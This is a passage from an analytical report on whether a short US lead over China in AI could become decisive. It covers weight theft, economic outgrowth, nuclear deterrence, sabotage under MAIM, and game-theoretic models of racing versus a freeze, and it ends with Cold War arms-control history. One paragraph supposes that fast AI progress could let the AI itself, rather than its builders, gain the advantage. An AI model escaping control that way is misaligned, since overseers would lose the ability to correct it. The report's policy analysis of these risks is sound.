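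Theft could close the gap much faster than copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would probably take much longer than a few months. A rival that stole the best model's weights would immediately erase the lead in models, but not the lead in compute. With a sixteenth as many chips, Chinese developers could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, and they would have less capacity for the next round of training. Aschenbrenner thinks China could still win after such a theft by taking fewer precautions.

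A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, because there would be no scientists to bribe or recruit as spies and the leader's AI would help defend against hacking. On this view, a head start of years would certainly be enough for one country to outgrow the world, and a head start of months might be. But the leader would also have to keep its best work secret throughout, and its companies make their money by selling that work. Sometimes companies reveal a lot without selling anything. Forethought thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it did better with more computing power to think with.

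### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economies of different sizes can grow at the same rate for decades without changing their relative size. Forethought's argument is that AGI could end this, because a country could turn its output directly into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, output follows

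Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country is twice as large as another and starts by growing at 5% a year, while the smaller one grows at 2.5%. After ten years it is three times as large, after 15 years five times, and after 19 years 21 times. Real economies would run out of something long before the formula's infinite growth in year 20, but the larger country could be dominant by then.

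Trade complicates this, since countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries cooperate, so it would need more than half. Forethought considers it possible for the United States to reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade might temporarily cut a country's output to a third. A government might accept that if it expected its economy to double every year afterwards.

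Forethought takes most seriously the objection that the technology would spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services to foreign manufacturers. For example, American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would add to Germany's industrial capacity. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid enormously profitable sales and leave some of the business to Chinese competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on AI chips.

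A seven-month lead in models matters little on this route. Even if output doubled every two years, a country seven months ahead would be only 22% richer than it would be without the lead. The size of its starting economy and its ability to keep technology from rivals for years matter far more. Rivals would also see the advantage developing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes the possibility that AGI arrives and not much happens, because its effects come slowly and competitors soon catch up.

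### Military superiority and nuclear weapons

A lead in AI could be decisive sooner if it were used in war. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

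His own figures suggest that a seven-month lead would not be enough to match the coalition's. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little more than ten years' worth per year. At that pace, seven months would be worth roughly six years of military technology. To match the coalition's lead in seven months, progress would have to run at 34 to 51 times its normal speed.

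A better weapon design is also of no use until someone builds the weapon in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that slow progress in robotics could hold up production. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) argues that a military may struggle to keep a large first-mover advantage where its AI builds on open civilian research, as with image recognition for reconnaissance. That argument is weaker now that the leading American companies keep more of their methods secret.

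Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of only a few months could be decisive therefore depends on attacks that need little manufacturing. Superhuman hackers might disable an enemy's armed forces, or small swarms of drones might threaten its leaders. Such attacks are the strongest reason to take a short lead seriously, because software can spread to every available chip within hours. But a rival's most important military systems may not be on any network a hacker can reach.

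Any such attack on China would have to deal with its nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it led to a very rapid leap in military power and also defeated nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage warheads, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As a sign of what is possible, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles.

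A defense that stopped 99% of nuclear missiles would still allow a disaster. If 300 were launched and each had a 1% chance of getting through, three would be expected to hit, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. Even at 99.9%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one hit. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city in one. Its leaders would need to be nearly certain that the defense would work, though they could never fully test it in advance.

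The rival would be uncertain too, which is dangerous even if the leader does not intend to attack. A government that merely suspects its submarines are no longer hidden may put its nuclear weapons on higher alert or require less evidence before launching them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would also encourage countries to automate nuclear decisions. AI could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war years before it enabled any country to win one.

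### Sabotage by a threatened rival

A country that expects to be permanently dominated has little reason to wait, and could hack American developers or sabotage or bomb their data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing leads to a dilemma, because a rival whose spies can steal the leader's work will keep up, while one whose spies can't has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

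Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and Washington would have less reason to race. The leader might work in secret, but it would be hard to hide so much electricity, construction and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, which would require it to be close behind and leave neither side time for safety. They also cite a war game about AI competition in which countries that were behind regularly attacked.

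One reply is that bombing America's data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, so China would be deterred as well. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might expect to keep a limited attack from escalating, especially if it used hackers or conventional weapons. Each side would have to guess how far the other would go.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They called the policy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If everyone believed the threats, nobody would try to build superintelligence, and the effect would resemble a mutual freeze near the most dangerous level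 of capability, without a treaty.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt it would last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving despite sabotage, as they would under a freeze on training, and eventually nobody would need a huge data centre to make further progress. Developers would also get better at resisting hackers. Cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage even in wars between capable states, so the threat might soon depend on missiles alone. The threat also works only if each government believes the other sees a project as dangerous enough to attack, and a false report about what a data centre was training could start a war.

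They can't say whether this arrangement would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than an open race. Its main weakness compared with a negotiated freeze is that it lacks agreed limits or inspections to show each side what the other is doing. But it plausibly describes what a frightened government might do, and a leader could face sabotage whether or not it had accepted MAIM as a policy. The leader may therefore lose its data centres just as its lead starts to grow, which threatens the second step of the chain.

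The leader would have to make similar threats to complete the fourth step. To stop a nuclear-armed China from catching up, it would have to cut off China's chips, disable its data centres or coerce its government. Export controls already restrict China's chip supply, but they only slow China down.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has been the only country with a revolutionary weapon before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Measured the same way as the AI lead, that lead was 49 months, seven times the current lead in models.

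The US nuclear monopoly didn't give Washington control over Moscow. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) concludes that the gap between the two countries was too small for American dominance. The American lead in overall power was much smaller than its lead in nuclear weapons, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviets had an enormous army within reach of Western Europe.

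Readers of KatjaGrace's post argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had been ruthless. One suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year, then made more bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government offered an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably decline. These are amateurs' guesses about something that never happened, but the actual history shows that a leader may be unable or unwilling to use even a long lead.

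AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that favour the leader. An AI model may help design its successor, so an AI lead could grow in a way that America's nuclear lead couldn't. A developer can also copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it has, whereas America had to make each bomb from scarce material.

Other differences favour the follower. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China has them now, so an American leader would face a deterrent that Truman didn't. China also starts only months behind the United States. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman take this as a warning that an AI project would leak too, so espionage doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases.

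The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a lead doesn't automatically become dominance, but weak evidence about an AI lead that grows a hundredfold in a few months. Such growth depends almost entirely on the research loop, which doesn't seem strong enough yet. If it stays that way, a seven-month lead is very unlikely to be decisive. If the loop becomes strong enough and the leader can keep the results to itself, a decisive advantage becomes a serious possibility, although nuclear weapons and the time it takes to build things would still be obstacles.

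### What the possibility does to the choice

A decisive advantage can matter to a government even if it thinks one is unlikely, because a small chance of dominating the world, or of being dominated, could outweigh many ordinary costs and benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing and a moratorium, represents the benefit of coming first as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

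Katzke and Futerman think that even rational, selfish countries would choose restraint if they trusted each other. In their example each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* should hold back too if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is more than one in nine. Changing the payoffs shows how the prospect of a decisive advantage affects this.

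| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for holding back alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | More than 11% |
| 8 | 0 | More than 33% |
| 8 | −8 | More than 82% |
| 11 | 0 | Racing is always better |

All these payoffs are invented. A bigger prize makes it harder to justify holding back, and fear of losing can matter as much as hope of winning. In the last row, winning alone is better than mutual restraint, so trusting the other country to hold back no longer helps. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

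Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than its believers suppose, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with their numbers a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival doesn't. Their case for restraint also needs the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. That claim seems reasonable, but it depends on what Beijing believes, which can't be inferred from the payoffs.

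Both papers also argue that the faster AI improves, the less likely anyone is to stay in control of it. The rapid improvement that would turn a short lead into a decisive one would also leave the least time to test each new system, so the AI itself might gain the advantage instead of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

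A government might accept those dangers if it thought losing was worse. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build it. The example doesn't consider that Washington might be able to lower the 20% by negotiating.

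A rival's likely response reduces what the leader can expect to gain from racing for a decisive advantage. If the leader has a 30% chance of reaching that advantage when nobody interferes, and a threatened rival would stop it half the time, the chance falls to 15%. Damage from sabotage or war would reduce the expected gain further. If both sides believe that the first to transformative AI gains a decisive advantage, the leader has more reason to race and the rival has more reason to attack.

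The prospect of a decisive advantage also makes a freeze harder to keep. Aschenbrenner regards a safety treaty as fanciful because a country that broke out of it could reach superintelligence before the others responded. Under Gan's formula, if a decisive advantage made cheating twice as tempting, the two countries would need twice as much monitoring.

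## Weighing lead, trend and risk in one decision

The self-interested case for a freeze rests on the fear of losing ground to rivals. Political scientists have studied this fear as a cause of war, and most of their reasoning also applies to a freeze.

### Why a declining country wants to settle early

War destroys things, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons rational governments could still fail to reach one. Each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have reasons to lie about them. Or they may understand each other perfectly but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

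Shifting power creates that lack of trust. Suppose country B is stronger today, but country A will be stronger next year. A wants to avoid a war now and would gladly promise to make only modest demands later. Once it is stronger, though, it will have reason to demand more, and no court can hold it to its promise. B knows this and may attack while it still has the advantage. Fearon stresses that B "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia in this way. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading Germany, and nobody would have believed a Russian promise to hold back.

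Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If both countries care enough about the future, B prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, B should fight when waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, the drop would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so by this formula no shift in power could justify a full-scale nuclear war.

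A declining nuclear power therefore needs a less damaging way to deal with the shift, and a freeze might be one. In Fearon's basic model, the rising country grows stronger whatever anyone agrees, so it can offer only a promise about its later behaviour. A freeze would limit the growth itself. Fearon accepts that a rising country may want such a limit if it removes its rival's reason to attack. A freeze on training would only partly limit that growth, because chip stocks would keep increasing.

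The United States is in B's position if its lead is shrinking, and China is if that lead is growing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one country builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that the rising country, by contrast, will keep the peace and go on growing. They cite Germany and Japan as exceptions, because both were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. In AI, growing means continuing to train models, so the rising country has little use for a freeze.

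### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the trend and the risk of catastrophe combine. The formula is only an illustration and comes from no published model. Let the American payoff be

(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (1 + lead/12),

with the lead in months. If the United States survives with no lead it gets 1, and if it survives with a year's lead it gets 2. A catastrophe gives it nothing, whoever caused it. Suppose that a mutual freeze has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a race has an 85% chance.

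| Choice | US lead at the date that matters | US payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual freeze | 7 months | 1.55 |
| Race with a growing lead | 14 months | 1.84 |
| Race with a shrinking lead | 2 months | 0.99 |

If the US lead is going to shrink to two months, the United States should want the freeze, because even a risk-free race would give it only 1.17. If its lead is going to double, it should race unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 28%.

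Doubling is a strong assumption. With a 15% risk, racing beats the freeze only if the lead reaches about ten months. The forecast for the end of 2027 is eight to 11 months, so it doesn't settle the choice even if every other number in the example is right. Racing would give 1.42 at eight months and 1.63 at 11. If the lead could only end up at 14 months or two, Washington should race only if it was at least 66% confident of 14.

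The formula also makes a year's lead worth as much as everything else a surviving country has. People who doubt that a lead can become a decisive advantage would reject this. If a year's lead adds only a quarter, the second factor becomes 1 + lead/48. The freeze then gives 1.12 and the race with a doubled lead gives 1.10, so the United States should freeze even if its lead is growing. The risk at which the better choice switches falls from 28% to 13%. A decisive advantage would have the opposite effect, because the payoff would jump once the lead was long enough.

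A freeze would also forgo the medicines, economic growth and other benefits that better models would have brought. Subtracting 0.2 from the freeze's payoff for these raises the 28% to 38%. Freezing and racing are then both worth about 1.35 to a country whose lead would stay at seven months. A country whose lead would shrink to two months should still freeze, unless the forgone benefits are worth more than 0.56, or over a third of the freeze's value. A short freeze would give up much less than a permanent one, because it would only delay most of the benefits.

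The 98% may be the most doubtful number. If both countries stopped for three years and learned nothing about safety, they would face much the same danger when they started again. A figure like 98% is justified only if the freeze lasts or if researchers use the time to make the next models safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything in their payoff tables except the order of the outcomes, and the same caution applies here.

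### Models in which the size of the lead matters

Most formal models of an AI race leave out whether the lead is growing or shrinking. They relate the gap between rivals at a single moment to the risks each will take.

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds transformative AI first. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of zero.

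With two teams that know each other's capability, a short calculation shows how careful the leader can afford to be. Let *h* be their hostility, so that a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *h*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level by choosing *s* − gap. It gains from overtaking if

*s* − gap > *s*(1 − *h*),

so the leader can't safely choose more than gap/*h*. If losing is as bad as a disaster, *h* is 1, and a gap of 0.1 leaves the leader with only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. A gap of 0.5 gives it 50%. With a gap of 1 it can take every precaution, because the follower couldn't win even by taking none. Halving the hostility doubles the safety that the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding more teams can make a disaster more likely.

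Later models put more weight on what the winner gains. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. In a 2022 draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a country that is behind will use a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. In their model, the country holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. The danger arises when it is capable and the rivalry is very hostile.

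*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, changes Armstrong's model by giving each country just two options. A country can race, which gives it an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which raises that chance to 100%. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C, which can be far more than the prize. The 15% risk is a judgement, since the survey estimates behind it range from a median of about 5% for human extinction to 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

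If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)),

where a higher σ means that the result depends more on luck. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale. A gap of 0.1 is therefore two-thirds of the ground that a racing follower makes up on a pausing leader. The scale doesn't convert into months.

Suppose the rival is pausing and would win with probability Q if both paused. A country should then pause too if

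C ≥ [W / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × Q − 1.

With W = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 5.18Q − 1. The table shows what a country gains and risks if it races while its rival pauses.

| | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning safely by racing alone | Chance of causing a catastrophe by racing alone | Cost of catastrophe above which it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
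| Either country, no gap | 50% | 69% | 12% | 1.59 |
| Leader, gap of 0.1 | 73% | 79% | 14% | 0.39 |
| Follower, gap of 0.1 | 27% | 53% | 9% | 2.79 |

Racing adds little to the leader's chance of winning, since the leader would probably win anyway, but it nearly doubles the follower's. The leader also takes the larger risk, because in this model only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and a racing leader is the more likely winner. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

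A mutual pause requires both countries to agree, so it can't happen until the follower is willing. With no gap between them, both would pause once the harm from a catastrophe reached 1.59 times the value of the prize. With a gap of 0.1, the leader would be willing to pause at 0.39 times the value of the prize, but the follower would not be willing until the harm reached 2.79 times.

Even then, a race remains possible. At a gap of 0.1, the leader pauses against a racing follower only if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 4.3 times the value of the prize. Between 2.79 and 4.3 times, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would pause alone once the loss reaches about 1.4 times the prize, but the follower would keep racing until it reaches about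 3.6 times. A leader far enough ahead to pause alone may therefore do so without persuading its rival to follow.

In the model, two countries that pause still develop superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, and one of them still wins. This is closer to pacing and does not meet this report's definition of a freeze. The game also has only one round, so no lead can grow or shrink. The preprint has not gone through peer review.

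Roussel and colleagues describe a 2026 RAND report that comes closer to including time, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. It compares countries' strategies, taking into account the returns on their investments along the way, their beliefs about the costs and when they expect AGI. It also combines the prisoner's dilemma with Katzke and Futerman's view that the obstacle is a lack of trust.

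*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players will race however large the shared catastrophe is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rival is certain to race and certain to beat anyone who holds back. Holding back then gives up the prize without reducing the risk of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. It does in Roussel's model, because a country that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and it wins safely. The argument for holding back unilaterally therefore depends on whether one country's restraint reduces the total risk. A mutual freeze avoids that difficulty if both countries keep to it.

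### Size and trend together

In the worked example, a growing lead makes the leader less willing to freeze, but in Roussel's model a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause. These results don't conflict, because the example compares a country's lead now with its lead later, while Roussel's model compares leads of different sizes at a single moment.

The formula from the worked example shows both effects. If today's lead were 12 months instead of seven and the future lead were still 14, the freeze would give 1.96 and the race 1.84. So a country 12 months ahead and gaining slowly should freeze, while one seven months ahead and gaining quickly should race.

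A country with a small and shrinking lead has a strong reason to sign a freeze, because the trend is against it. But because the gap is small, it also has a strong reason to cut corners while there is no agreement, and to cheat once there is one. Such a country might sincerely propose a freeze and still race as hard as it could until its rival accepted, which the rival could easily mistake for hypocrisy.

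### The problem of consent

The same example can include China. Suppose China's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe *divided* by (1 + US lead/12), so each month behind makes China worse off.

| Outcome | US payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual freeze, US lead of 7 months | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Race, US lead grows to 14 months | 1.84 | 0.39 |
| Race, US lead shrinks to 2 months | 0.99 | 0.73 |

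When both governments believe the same forecast, the country losing ground would accept a freeze at any level of risk, while the country gaining ground would accept one only if the risk of racing were above about 28%. This conflict of interests doesn't depend on the particular numbers, but it is a coincidence that the threshold is nearly the same whichever country is gaining.

If Beijing believes that only a country losing ground would ask for a freeze, an American proposal also gives it a reason to refuse. Ma Jihua's accusation in Global Times follows this reasoning. Washington could reply that its lead is growing and that it wants a freeze for safety, but it would have a reason to say this whether or not it was true, so the claim alone would be unlikely to persuade Beijing.

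### Fear of the same catastrophe

If the risk is high enough, both countries will consent to a freeze, whichever one is gaining. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how high the risk has to be when rivals can keep adjusting their speed. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

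The result depends on the risk of disaster per unit of time, averaged in a particular way over a long race.

| Risk of disaster | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms can't sustain pacing |
| Between the two thresholds | The firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | The firms can sustain pacing, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

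With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, both would fall by half. Investing in safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well as making the models safer.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace its development with safety research can then race throughout the delay before its rival notices. With *g* = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed development, which the rival may never win back. Pacing fails with even the shortest delay when the risk is low, but can survive any delay when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, it can survive delays only up to a certain length.

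That limit rises steeply with the risk. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a risk that stays constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it.

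Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy is less welcome for Washington, because the leading firm gives up its entire lead. The follower races until it draws level, while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait for it, and then both advance together. The selfish argument for a freeze assumes that the leader can keep its lead. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting would take too long.

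This model's players are firms that care only about profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Governments would also care about deaths from a disaster, which should make pacing easier. They may also care about military advantage, which the model leaves out and which could make pacing harder.

### Not knowing who will gain

The two governments might also agree to a freeze because they expect different trends. In the worked example, both accept a freeze at any level of risk if Washington expects the US lead to shrink and Beijing expects it to grow, because each believes a freeze would stop its own position from getting worse. But governments are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake, where each is confident that it will gain and both refuse.

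Fearon describes a similar case of mutual confidence before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI developers would have the same difficulty, because a company can't fully demonstrate an unreleased model or a new training method without helping its rivals copy it.

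The two governments are more likely to agree to a freeze if they share the same uncertainty about the American lead than if they disagree about it. Suppose both expect the lead to end up at either 14 months or two months, and they agree on the probability of each. With a 15% risk from racing, Washington prefers the freeze if the chance of a 14-month lead is below 66%, and Beijing prefers it if that chance is above 33%. Both would therefore sign if the chance is between 33% and 66%.

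Uncertainty about the trend isn't enough to get both governments to sign a freeze unless they also face a shared danger. If racing were as safe as freezing, Washington would sign only at probabilities below 42% and Beijing only at probabilities above 57%, so no probability would satisfy both. The ranges start to overlap when the risk from racing reaches about 6.5%, far below the 28% needed when both governments are sure of the trend.

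Better information could therefore prevent an agreement. Measurements since early 2025 have shown no clear trend, so both governments can reasonably doubt whether the lead is growing or shrinking. If the American restrictions on remote access and distillation succeed, both may be confident by the end of 2027 that it is growing, and Washington would lose its selfish reason to sign. A freeze that serves both countries may be easier to negotiate while the trend is still unclear.

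Results from the race models are mixed on whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find, to their surprise, that the more teams know about one another, the greater the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find opposing effects, because countries may compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. Powell gives a historical example in which learning more about an opponent made war more likely. During the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came once the British government had learned enough to conclude that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

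This doesn't justify poor inspections. Inspectors don't need to know which country would have won the race to check whether a country is complying with a freeze, but in practice the same visit to a data centre could reveal both.

### Paying the country that expects to gain

If both governments are sure of the trend and the risk isn't high enough, the country losing ground can still offer something in return for a freeze. Fearon points to the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. In a freeze, the compensation would go to the country that gives up its expected growth.

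The United States could accept a smaller lead to persuade China to agree to a freeze. In the worked example, when the American lead is about to shrink to two months, China gets 0.73 from racing and 0.62 from a freeze that leaves it seven months behind. It would accept a freeze that left it about four months behind. The United States would then get 1.32, compared with the 0.99 it could expect from a race. Freezing the lead anywhere between almost nothing and four months would leave both countries better off than racing. To reach such a deal, the United States might stop training first and let China continue up to an agreed level.

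If the American lead is growing, China has to make the concession. The United States would need a frozen lead of at least 10.6 months to match what it expects from racing, and China would accept a lead of up to about 18 months. Beijing seems very unlikely to halt its own developers while American ones move further ahead, so China would probably have to offer something outside AI.

Advanced chips are an obvious concession for Washington to offer, but a risky one, because they would help China catch up faster after a breakout. Fearon describes the same problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that concessions are safer in small steps, because a large, sudden shift in power makes bargaining fail. Delivering a few chips at a time would therefore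 be less dangerous than making one large delivery.

Lower tariffs, access to American AI services or a share of the profits from AI would add less to China's ability to break out. Sharing the benefits would also reduce the winner's advantage. In Roussel's model, with a gap of 0.1, cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold for pausing from 2.79 to 1.65, so China would pause even if a catastrophe would do much less harm.

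Payments spread over several years bring back the problem of trust, because the country that pays may stop once it no longer needs the other's consent. Paying monthly for as long as the freeze lasts would help, since either country could stop complying when the other did. This works less well if one side gains so much from breaking the agreement that it no longer cares about the remaining payments.

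Domestic politics could prevent a deal even if it served both countries. Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer a costly war to a good settlement if winning would help it stay in power. Roussel and colleagues similarly note that concern about the next presidential election can lead an American governing party to act against the country's long-term interests. The party's opponents could easily attack any payment to Beijing, while voters would never see the catastrophe or lost lead that the deal prevented.

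## Testing the argument against Cold War choices by the leading power

For most of the first 25 years of the Cold War, the United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and several times it considered agreements to limit both countries. If leading powers reason selfishly about their leads, American officials should have proposed limits when they expected to lose ground and refused them when they expected to gain. Moscow should have refused any limit that would keep it behind. Four decisions between 1946 and 1972 provide a rough test of these predictions.

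### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, drafted the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which proposed that an international authority control the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan relied more on the authority's ownership of these materials and plants than on inspections. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces the design to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy.

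Officials disagreed about how long secrecy would protect the American monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. The government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted three or four.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. Under it, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took hold. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Moscow wanted to keep its veto and abolish the bombs before setting up the international authority, arguing that it couldn't bargain fairly with a country that held a monopoly. Ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland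 abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb.

The plan is an awkward example of preserving a lead, because it would have ended with the United States having no atomic bombs. As the plan was carried out in stages, however, the Soviet Union would have refrained from building a bomb while the United States still had its own, and afterwards only the Americans would have had experience of building one. The American monopoly ended in August 1949, much closer to the scientists' forecast than to Groves's.

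### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

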